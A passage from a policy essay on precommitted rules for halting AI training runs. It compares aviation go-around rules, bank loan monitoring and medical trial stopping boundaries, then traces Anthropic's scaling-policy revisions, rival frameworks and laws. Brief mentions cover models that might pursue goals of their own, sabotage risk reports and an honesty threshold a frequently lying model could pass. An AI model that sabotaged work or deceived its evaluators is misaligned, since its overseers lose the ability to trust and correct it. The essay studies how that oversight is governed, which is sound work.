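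Blajev and Curtis suggest allowing some exceptions, on terms set before the descent. A company might require a go-around if the aircraft has not touched down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway. In their briefing, the crew could agree to allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway, if the company's conditions for doing so were met, or confirm the seven-second limit on a short, slippery one. This lets them account for the day's conditions before they are tempted to land. A developer could do the same before each training run by deciding which triggers to relax and recording why.

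*Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (2026), a notice from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, reports that more crews are continuing unstable approaches to a landing. It estimates that doing so makes an adverse event, usually a hard landing or a tail strike, 80 to 100 times more likely. That estimate appears to use a stable approach as its baseline, but a pilot in an unstable approach needs to compare landing with going around. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), a trade-press commentary on the notice, still puts compliance with go-around rules at 3 to 5 per cent and calls the problem decades old.

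The CAA leaves the final decision with the aircraft's commander but restricts the reasons for continuing. The commander should be able to name a specific hazard that makes going around the greater risk, such as a fault in the aircraft. Schedule pressure and unease about the manoeuvre do not count. This escape clause puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to use it. An AI developer could adopt a similar one, under which the head of training may continue after a trigger only by naming a danger that halting would create, and a belief that the test set-up was probably careless would not qualify.

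The notice also explains how people come to stop following a rule. Most unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing, which crews and airlines can mistake for evidence that they had enough safety margin. If one warning in five is real, a developer that ignores its first three warnings has about an even chance that all three were false. If they were, it might well conclude that its trigger was too sensitive.

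Two or so airlines told Blajev and Curtis, off the record, that their crews follow the rule nearly 100 per cent of the time, so high compliance is possible. Blajev and Curtis think that automated alerts could be the single most effective improvement. An alert would show whether the trigger had been met, so a junior pilot wouldn't have to challenge the captain's opinion of the approach. They also want airlines to set compliance targets and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. Pilots would still make the decision, but it would be much harder for them to break the rule unnoticed.

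### Lenders who avoided the trigger

An aircraft records its speed even if the pilot ignores the trigger, but in other organisations the person bound by the rule also supplies the information that triggers it. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied a bank's commercial loans. When a borrower's risk rating worsened, the bank monitored the lending officer more closely or reassigned the loan to another officer. Both measures reduced escalation of commitment, but some officers resisted downgrading their borrowers.

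Their resistance is understandable. Before the bank attached consequences to a downgrade, an officer could admit that a borrower was in trouble and keep managing the loan. Afterwards, an officer who admitted this faced supervision or lost the account. The bank may therefore have known less about its riskiest loans, which is harmful even apart from escalation, because a bank also uses ratings to judge how much it could lose.

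For an AI developer, a warning that staff never report does as much damage as one that managers ignore. If staff withhold one warning in seven, a rule that always halts loses its advantage over the ordinary judge. The withheld warnings are also unlikely to be a random sample. Nobody can hide a model that has attacked another company, but the 3 trials out of 200 are open to argument. If reporting them would certainly stop a $480 million run, somebody will ask whether the model really "used" the password or merely printed it. A developer is under the same pressure when it writes the risk assessments that determine whether it must pause.

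Making the first consequence milder might encourage honesty, but the bank's experience gives only limited support for this. Its officers faced only closer monitoring or the loss of an account, both far less drastic than a halt, and some still resisted. The finding also counts against replacing the decision-maker, the remedy that worked best in the experiments with executives, because a new person can't correct a mistake that the old one has kept out of the records. A better remedy is to have someone else do the measuring, preferably someone who loses nothing when the trigger fires.

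### Stopping boundaries in medical trials

Each time researchers look at interim results from a drug trial, they have to decide whether to stop it. If they stop because of a fluke, they may never learn whether the drug works, and if they wait too long, more patients come to harm. Many trials give this decision to an independent committee, along with a statistical boundary for stopping.

Suppose a trial has two groups of equal size, with a deaths among patients on the drug and b among those on a placebo. If the drug makes no difference, each death is equally likely to occur in either group, and

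z = (a − b)/√(a + b)

will usually be fairly close to zero. A researcher who looks only once, at the end, might call the drug harmful if z is above 1.96, which would happen by chance about 2.5 per cent of the time. Looking repeatedly gives chance more opportunities, so the boundary divides the 2.5 per cent among the looks. One simple scheme does this in proportion to the number of deaths so far. When 5 per cent of the expected deaths have occurred, the committee can use only 0.125 per cent, and z has to be above about 3.0. The boundary can therefore stop a trial very early, but only on very strong evidence.

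The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial became the best-known example. In the 1980s, doctors were giving heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients who had them were more likely to die. The trial tested whether three of these drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, saved lives. DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that the investigators had planned to test only for a benefit. In March 1987, three months before the first patient enrolled, the monitoring board added a stopping boundary for harm, though it did not expect to need one.

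The table shows the sudden deaths at each stage and z, calculated with the simplified formula above. The September figures cover all three drugs, while the April figures cover only encainide and flecainide.

| | Deaths on the drugs | Deaths on placebo | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as the board saw them | 19 | 3 | 3.4 |
| September 1988, with late reports added | 22 | 10 | 2.1 |
| April 1989 | 33 | 9 | 3.7 |

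The board chose to look at the September figures without knowing which group was taking the drugs, although it had the right to find out, so it could not tell whether the drugs were helping or harming patients. With only about 5 per cent of the expected deaths having occurred, it decided to wait six months. In retrospect, the difference between the groups had already crossed the boundary for harm, but it would not have done so if clinics had reported all the deaths on time.

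In late January 1989, the trial's data centre warned the sponsor, a US public research institute, that the difference between the groups had grown. On 2 March the board learned which group was which. It asked for checks of the treatment codes and a search for unreported deaths, and in mid-April it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. The trial had recruited 2,309 patients by 30 March, according to its *Preliminary report* (1989). In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died or suffered cardiac arrest, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

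The trial partly answers the novelty objection. Most doctors expected the drugs to help, but the trigger still worked because it counted sudden deaths, so nobody had to know in advance how a drug might cause them. Writing a halt rule around harmful outcomes likewise requires much less foresight than listing the ways a system might fail. However, such a trigger fires only after people have been harmed. That is tolerable when each patient's death adds a little evidence, but not when the first bad outcome could be a catastrophe.

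The board called its boundary advisory because it did not want to be bound by a formula. A one-way rule would have forced a halt in September. Late reports soon weakened the figures that would have triggered it, but halting would still have been right. At least 11 more patients on the drugs died suddenly before the April meeting, although some of them might have died anyway. But the board had a sensible reason to wait, because if it had stopped the trial and the evidence had then weakened, doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs to far more people than the trial enrolled.

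The board kept moricizine in the trial because few patients had taken it and its early results were slightly favourable. But it had the trial redesigned to add a placebo group for the first two weeks of treatment. In April 1991 those two weeks showed 12 sudden deaths on moricizine and 3 on placebo. The difference did not cross the boundary, and the board let the trial continue for three months. By July the count was 15 to 3 and the main part of the trial had less than a 10 per cent chance of showing a benefit, so the board recommended stopping. DeMets and Friedman argue that a board has to consider all the evidence, with the boundary as a guide. The redesign supports them, because no boundary could have revealed a danger in a period that had no comparison group.

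The board had advantages that the pilots and lending officers lacked. Its members were independent of the investigators who had designed the trial. Deaths are hard to relabel, and patients received either a drug or a matching placebo, so doctors would have found it difficult to bias their reports in the drug's favour. But one famous success is weak evidence about independent committees in general. The trial's sponsor was a public institute with no drug to sell, whereas an AI developer would be paying for a panel that could delay its main product.

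### An outside panel for a training run

The cautious safety officer in the break-even example lost 345, less than would be lost under a perfectly obeyed rule. An independent panel that did as well would be better than automatic halting. The panel would need its own access to the model's logs, because otherwise it would know only what the testing team chose to report. It would also have to be in place before the run began. DeMets and Friedman advise the same timing for trial boards, because the first results their board saw already pointed to harm.

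Speed is a bigger problem. About eleven weeks passed between the data centre's warning and the board's recommendation, and the invented training run lasts only twelve. If the panel needs even two weeks to investigate, the head of training will usually decide whether the run continues in the meantime. An automatic stop until the panel reports would remove that decision. The trial board had good reason not to stop first and check afterwards, because it could not easily have restarted a trial after telling doctors that the drug might kill their patients. A developer that can resume its run would mainly lose time from an unnecessary stop.

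The automatic stop would still give staff a reason to keep quiet about ambiguous warnings, as the bank's lending officers did. That reason would be weaker if the panel could clear a harmless warning in two days instead of a month.

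## Case study: Anthropic's pledge to pause

The bank's lending officers resisted downgrading their borrowers because a downgrade had consequences for them. Something similar seems to have happened at Anthropic, which promised in 2023 to stop work on any model it could not make safe. It dropped the promise in February 2026, and Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, said one reason was that the promise had put pressure on the company's risk assessments. Anthropic never had to halt under the pledge, so nobody knows whether it would have. But its published revisions show how it treated the pledge as its most expensive requirement came closer to taking effect.

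### The pledge and its exceptions

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect in September 2023. It followed a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group now called METR, were developing. The policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels, which required stricter safeguards against misuse and theft as Anthropic's models became more capable. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards did not keep up with its models' capabilities.

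Anthropic described the safeguards for the second and third levels, ASL-2 and ASL-3, in some detail, but had not written the ASL-4 safeguards. It promised to write them before it reached ASL-3, and warned that they might depend on unsolved research problems. It was therefore promising to pause until it met a standard, without knowing how hard that standard would be to meet.

The pledge also had an escape clause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces the clause through the policy's versions. In version 1, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. Version 2, from October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival without equivalent safeguards had passed, or was about to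 pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate.

The wider exception covers much more than an extreme emergency. In the invented training run, a rival about to release a product is not an extreme emergency, but it could have met the wider clause if the rival's safeguards were weaker. Yet Anthropic put this exception in a footnote, while its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) opened by calling itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), opened with the same words.

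The table lists the revisions that bear most directly on halting.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Implied duty to pause, with a narrow escape clause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause; a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own leads to more testing instead of stricter safeguards |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more commitment to define the tests for each level before reaching it |
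| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general duty to pause; duties to delay in two situations |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | States that Anthropic may pause even when it has no duty to |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Settles a doubtful case about AI-driven research against counting it as a trigger |

Some changes made the policy stricter. Version 2.0 added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and version 2.1 added one for models that help state weapons programmes. But several changes eased requirements that Anthropic had just missed or was about to face. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard.

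Anthropic gave a reason for each revision. It said that frequent deadlines led to rushed tests, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address. Both reasons may be right. But Barro and Gordon warned that reputation works badly when outsiders can't tell whether somebody has broken a promise, and that is hard to tell with almost all of these revisions.

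### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It argues that if one developer paused while its competitors carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

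In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and governments had moved slowly. It also doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. The research institute RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose.

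The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public but non-binding goals, and Risk Reports every three to six months that explain why the company thinks it is right to continue. Two duties to delay development and deployment remain:

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
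- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic has to halt if its lead is large enough to allow it, or if every other developer is already careful. A single careless rival close to the frontier cancels both duties. The second duty resembles the conditional promise that worked in the two-developer game, but with five developers, one holdout releases Anthropic. Uncertainty also releases it, because both duties require evidence about competitors that the company admits it will often lack. Anthropic's policy thus puts the burden of proof on the case for halting, whereas Britain's aviation regulator puts it on the pilot who wants to continue an unstable landing.

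Later versions changed little about this. In a note on version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had always been free to pause in any circumstances and was only saying so more clearly. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where it has no duty to. Formally this is a one-way rule, but it requires halts so rarely that nearly every decision to pause is left to Anthropic's discretion.

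Version 3.4 also clarified what counts as highly capable. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but something else, such as a shortage of chips, kept overall progress steady. It intends the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. Both duties to delay depend on the same definition, so they wouldn't apply in that case either.

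### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and began pushing for the rewrite a month later. He says the main aims were to get safeguards built, to try out measures that governments might later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never one of them.

Karnofsky thinks ASL-3 largely achieved the first aim. Anthropic had to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons, which took work from many teams with other priorities. A published requirement got them to cooperate. The results for security were more mixed. The company concentrated on preventing theft of its models, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its network, and he worries that it neglected more ordinary protections.

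Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the capabilities requiring the levels above ASL-3 within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from state-backed hackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff could gamble on long shots, or they could improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon. Neither approach had the urgency of the work on ASL-3. Karnofsky compares this to running a race, where he is faster if he aims for a personal best than he would be if he aimed for a world record.

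Economic theory supports his point. If the safeguards in the worked example had cost 100 instead of 10, the developer would have skipped them even if it was sure the halt would follow. The threat would then have produced only halts, leaving society worse off than under discretion. An achievable goal can work without such a threat. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished building an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons safeguards, almost three months early. But a company that chooses its goals because they are achievable will leave out those it could meet only by pausing.

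Karnofsky next argues that pausing alone would do little good. He expects a long period in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe, but can't convince anyone that they are dangerous either. For example, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that a model would help someone make biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks a company that paused on evidence like this would look alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He also thinks a call for everyone to slow down is more persuasive from a company that is winning.

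He accepts that pausing alone might be right one day, and has private notes on when. He won't commit to those conditions because they depend on the political situation and on who would find the evidence convincing. This extends the novelty objection, since even people who foresee the danger perfectly when they write a rule may be unable to predict whether halting will persuade anyone else to halt.

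His most troubling argument is that the policy made honest assessment harder. If Anthropic had found that a model reached one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could badly damage the company and, he thought, do the public little good. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgments as a result.

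Karnofsky was defending his own policy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral witness. But his admission is unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable. It is also consistent with a note Anthropic published on 10 February 2026. The company had concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached one of its thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that this ability was becoming harder to rule out and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

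The sequence is less damning than it looks. Reaching that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, which is much less demanding than a pause. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and Karnofsky had been working on the new policy for a year. The note shows that the decision depended on judgment, which pressure could have affected, but not that the judgment was wrong.

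Anthropic was also unsure when it made its decision about biological weapons in May 2025, and it chose caution. It could do so with little disruption because the ASL-3 safeguards were nearly ready. The same caution about a higher threshold might have stopped its work for years. A company may therefore be scrupulous about triggers that barely disrupt its work and much less so about very disruptive ones, although the very disruptive ones are presumably meant for the worst dangers.

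Anthropic responded by removing the consequence. The bank's experience suggested keeping it and having somebody else do the measuring, which would have reduced the pressure. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a model is highly capable and the company has removed important information from the public Risk Report. Karnofsky defended this partly because impartial reviewers are hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends at the organisations that could do the reviews and may become donors to them.

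Outside measurement has since become more practical. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have staff inside the company with employee-like access to its models. Evaluators who depend on Anthropic for that access may still hesitate to report a finding that would stop its work, but they would have much less to lose than Anthropic would.

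### The critics and GovAI

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. When he challenged them over what he saw as a broken promise not to push AI capabilities forward, they answered that any such promise had been vague and that he should hold them to the policy instead. In his view, a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not made one. If Anthropic had meant to pause only if its rivals did, he argues, it could have written that in the policy.

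One defender replied that the policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that whether the company might later change the policy was a separate question. The defender was right, but had conceded Habryka's main point. A clear trigger is useful to outsiders only if they also have some idea of how long it will stay in force.

Other critics said that people had relied on the pledge, even in choosing their careers. Karnofsky accepted that this was probably partly true, but was surprised that so few people could say who had promised what, and to whom. He also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Habryka gives a specific number of conversations, but they were private. The public wording is better evidence for his account, because few readers would take "a public commitment" to mean a plan that the company might revise.

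Another critic attacked Anthropic's argument that if careful developers slow down, careless ones will take the lead. A developer that drops its precautions to keep up with a careless rival is no longer careful, and having a careful developer at the frontier was the reason for wanting it to keep up. Anthropic can answer that it kept all its existing safeguards and gave up only future ones. That answer gets weaker as models approach the capabilities that the future safeguards were meant for.

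Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause when required, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would encourage it to argue that its models added little to the total risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge openly, which they preferred. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, so they thought the public lost less than it seemed to.

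They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the pledge would have caused a scandal, but admitting to high risk in a Risk Report and justifying the decision to continue probably won't. They also point out that Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now promises weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

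Williams and Freund's three options leave out a narrower pledge. Anthropic could have promised to stop for a fixed period, such as two months, whenever outside evaluators could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. The company would have given up far less than in a pause of several years, and its own assessors would have been under less pressure. Williams and Freund do suggest other modest commitments that Anthropic could have made alone, such as requiring its board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability.

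### Three readings of the change

Supporters of precommitted halts can see the episode as an example of time inconsistency. By 2026 Anthropic had received most of the benefits the pledge could bring. It had built the ASL-3 safeguards, gained a reputation for caution, and seen OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopt similar frameworks. The pledge's remaining effects were mostly drawbacks, and the company dropped it when its leaders thought they might begin within two years.

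Anthropic gave up the pledge before it had to pause, whereas a company that wanted only the pledge's benefits would have kept it until that day. Karnofsky says the pledge was already distorting the company's work every day, and that abandoning it at the last moment would have sent a worse signal to other developers. But a company that simply expected to break its promise might also have dropped it early, to limit the embarrassment.

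Time inconsistency also requires that the original plan was sound. If pausing alone would only have given careless rivals the lead, as Karnofsky believes, then pausing was already a bad plan in 2023.

Perhaps Anthropic learned that the rule was bad, in which case its reasons should rest on things it didn't know in 2023. The ambiguity of the thresholds and the pressure on risk assessment are reasons of this kind, but competition is not. METR's original proposal had already discussed the danger that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and had recommended an escape clause for it. Karnofsky says he already doubted in 2023 that a company could protect its models from state hackers if AI advanced quickly. He says the lack of regulation was not a recent discovery either. So learning explains some of Anthropic's reasons well, but not the one it put in the policy itself.

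The pledge was strong enough to get safeguards built and to make some findings very unwelcome. It could hardly have put enormous pressure on the risk assessments if everyone at Anthropic had expected to ignore it. But nothing public suggests that it could have stopped a training run. The board could change it, the escape clause was wide, and Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that he didn't expect any leading developer to pause for long because of such a policy.

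Internal records could settle much of this. Plans for a pause, such as finding other uses for its computers or warning investors, would show that Anthropic took the duty seriously. Drafts of the new policy written before Anthropic's leaders expected to reach the higher thresholds would favour learning as the explanation, whereas a first draft written just after such a forecast would favour time inconsistency. Karnofsky started on the rewrite in February 2025, so it was not a sudden reaction, but the date does not show what the leaders were forecasting at the time.

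Anthropic's future behaviour will also be evidence of whether competition was the real obstacle to pausing. If it was, the company should accept a binding halt once its rivals face the same one. Amodei's call for a law that blocks unsafe training is consistent with this, though it is easy to ask for a law that may never pass. A better test would come if Anthropic were clearly ahead with a highly capable model, because it would then have a duty to delay and could not blame its rivals if it didn't.

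On present evidence, Anthropic probably removed its general duty to pause partly because of what it had learned and partly because of competitive pressure. It had learned how the prospect of an expensive pause affects the people doing the measuring. But it could have responded by handing the measuring to someone else or shortening the pause. Competitive pressure, which the company had known about from the start, explains why it removed the duty instead better than anything it learned.

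No public evidence suggests that sunk costs influenced Anthropic's decision. Its stated reasons all concern the future, mainly what it would lose to rivals by stopping. No warning came late in an expensive training run, so the situation Staw studied did not arise. People rarely admit to honouring sunk costs, so Anthropic's silence about them is only weak evidence that they played no part. But Anthropic had also invested more than two years in the policy itself. Escalation of commitment would have led Karnofsky, who helped invent the policy, to defend it, but he argued for replacing it.

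### Restraint without a trigger

Anthropic has held back several times since it dropped the pledge. In April 2026, two months after version 3.0 of its policy, it limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because of the model's skill at hacking. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. The old policy would not have required these precautions. As Williams and Freund note, it listed hacking only as something the company was assessing, not as a formal category, and version 3.0 removed even that.

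This is good evidence for the novelty objection, because Anthropic used its discretion to deal with a danger that the list of triggers left out. It is also a reason to prefer one-way rules to rigid ones, since Anthropic would have been just as free to restrict the model under the old pledge. The decision was easier than halting in the middle of training, because Anthropic had a finished model, could give it to some organisations, and needed only a few months to prepare safeguards for the rest.

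In late November Amodei announced more delays. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei wrote, as quoted by Johnson, that the systems for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring. The six-week delay to pretraining was meant mainly to protect the next model from theft and improve its alignment, or how well it follows people's intentions and values. According to Nolan, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

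The pretraining delay is a small version of what the old pledge would have required at its higher levels, where Anthropic would have had to secure its models before making them much more capable. Lotz quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Karnofsky had thought meeting the old requirements might take years. Anthropic has therefore shown that it will choose a delay that leaves it among the leaders, but this is much weaker evidence that it would choose one that could make it fall behind them.

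The company was also under outside pressure. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. Anthropic's concern for its reputation may have led to the delay, much as Karnofsky would predict, but such pressure rises and falls with public attention. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

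That is roughly what one would expect from a company acting at its own discretion. Each time, Anthropic held back because its leaders wanted to, but the pledge was meant for times when they didn't want to. The company says it will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Unless it publishes its criteria, outsiders won't be able to tell whether it met a standard or decided it had waited long enough.

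## What companies and laws now commit to

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its general duty to pause. Four other developers also wrote halts into the frontier safety frameworks they published in 2025, and the table gives their terms.

| Developer and version | Condition | What stops | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches "Critical" capability before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Further development | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision |
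| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level without an adequate safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable | Release and, for some risks, large-scale internal use | An internal governance body |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk enough | Development | Senior managers |
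| xAI, August 2025 | Letting a system run would "materially and unjustifiably" raise the chance of a catastrophe | The running system, temporarily | xAI |

Only OpenAI and Meta promised to stop development. Google DeepMind mentioned pausing development in the first version of its safety framework, in 2024, but as an alternative to measures such as more precise testing.

OpenAI's trigger would fire very late. A model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. Nobody could confirm this until the acceleration had already lasted that long. A model also reaches the level if OpenAI judges it to be a superhuman AI researcher, and the people making that judgment would then have to stop their own work.

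OpenAI also has an escape clause that lets it lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It must publicly announce the change, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. This is stricter than Anthropic's old footnote, which applied even if a rival was only about to pass a threshold. Having to announce the change makes the clause unpleasant to use. But a halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so lowering the required safeguards could also end the halt.

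Meta promises to stop only if its model would "uniquely" enable an attack. The promise no longer applies if another company's model already makes the same attack possible, so a careless rival can release Meta from it without Meta having to announce anything.

xAI set the most exact conditions, though for release and not for training. Its model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 dangerous questions about biology, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. A machine could apply both limits, but a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass the second.

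All four policies are pledges that the companies can revise. OpenAI's comes closest to a rule that a named person must carry out, because its chief executive is responsible for the decision and the board can overrule him. But a chief executive usually has more to lose from a halt than anyone else in the company.

### How the frameworks score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The best score for commitments to halt was 50 per cent, and eight developers scored 25 per cent or less. Most used phrases like "may consider" when they wrote about pausing, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Several, including Meta, measured their own risk against their competitors', which Stelling and colleagues warn could let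 standards fall across the industry.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, but two months later it replaced the policy that had received that score. Some other developers had already weakened their commitments without explaining why.

Most developers could promise much more just by matching what rivals have already promised. A developer that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median of 18 per cent.

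The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. An airline would score well because its rule on unstable approaches has a clear trigger and response, yet crews obey such rules about 3 per cent of the time. A developer with a vague policy might still stop when it mattered, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

### Duties to publish and duties to halt

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but the framework doesn't have to include a halt. If a developer promises a halt and breaks that promise, the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that nobody is sure what counts as a violation. For the developer in the invented training run, a $1 million fine would cost less than the month it would lose by stopping.

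A developer may be able to avoid a penalty by changing its framework. SB 53 allows this and gives the developer 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could apparently drop a promise to halt on the day the halt was triggered and explain why a few weeks later. The law also gives developers a reason to write vaguely, because it punishes them for breaking promises they didn't have to make.

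New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's law. From January 2027, developers will have to publish and follow their policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but the act will not require them to halt.

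European Union law comes closest to imposing a legal duty to halt. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing a code of practice. Under Measure 4.2 of the code, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must reduce them to an acceptable level before proceeding, and must withhold or recall the model where necessary. The measure makes no exception for developers whose rivals continue.

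The weakness is that the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and then decides whether it has met them. The head of training could comply in week eleven by concluding that 3 trials out of 200 were acceptable. The European Commission can challenge that conclusion, ask the company to withdraw a model from the market, and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For a company with sales of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million, more than the cost of the entire hypothetical training run. So Europe has a named authority that can stop a model, but its power mostly concerns models on the market. During training, the duty still depends on the developer's own assessment.

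The US government has only voluntary arrangements. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up a pre-release review of frontier models and lets developers decline it. President Trump had revoked a mandatory scheme on his first day back in office.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would be far stronger than any of these. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, along with systems that showed certain warning traits, and pause advanced development under a new federal department. The traits would act as triggers that no company could waive. It would also bind every American rival at once, which a company's own pledge can't do. The bill has not become law, and a later Congress could repeal it if it did.

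### The turn towards slowing together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories, who included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

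The statement's signers commit to nothing and ask only for the option of buying time, but it may still have been useful. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it to help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. In the two-developer game, a conditional promise works only if the other side would rather halt together than race. The more than a thousand signatures are some evidence that many people at rival companies would rather halt together, though most of them don't decide whether their company does.

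In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

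He explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn what goes wrong from current models. If he is right, a halt would have been a waste in 2023 but could be very valuable now, and a rule written in 2023 might have stopped the wrong training run.

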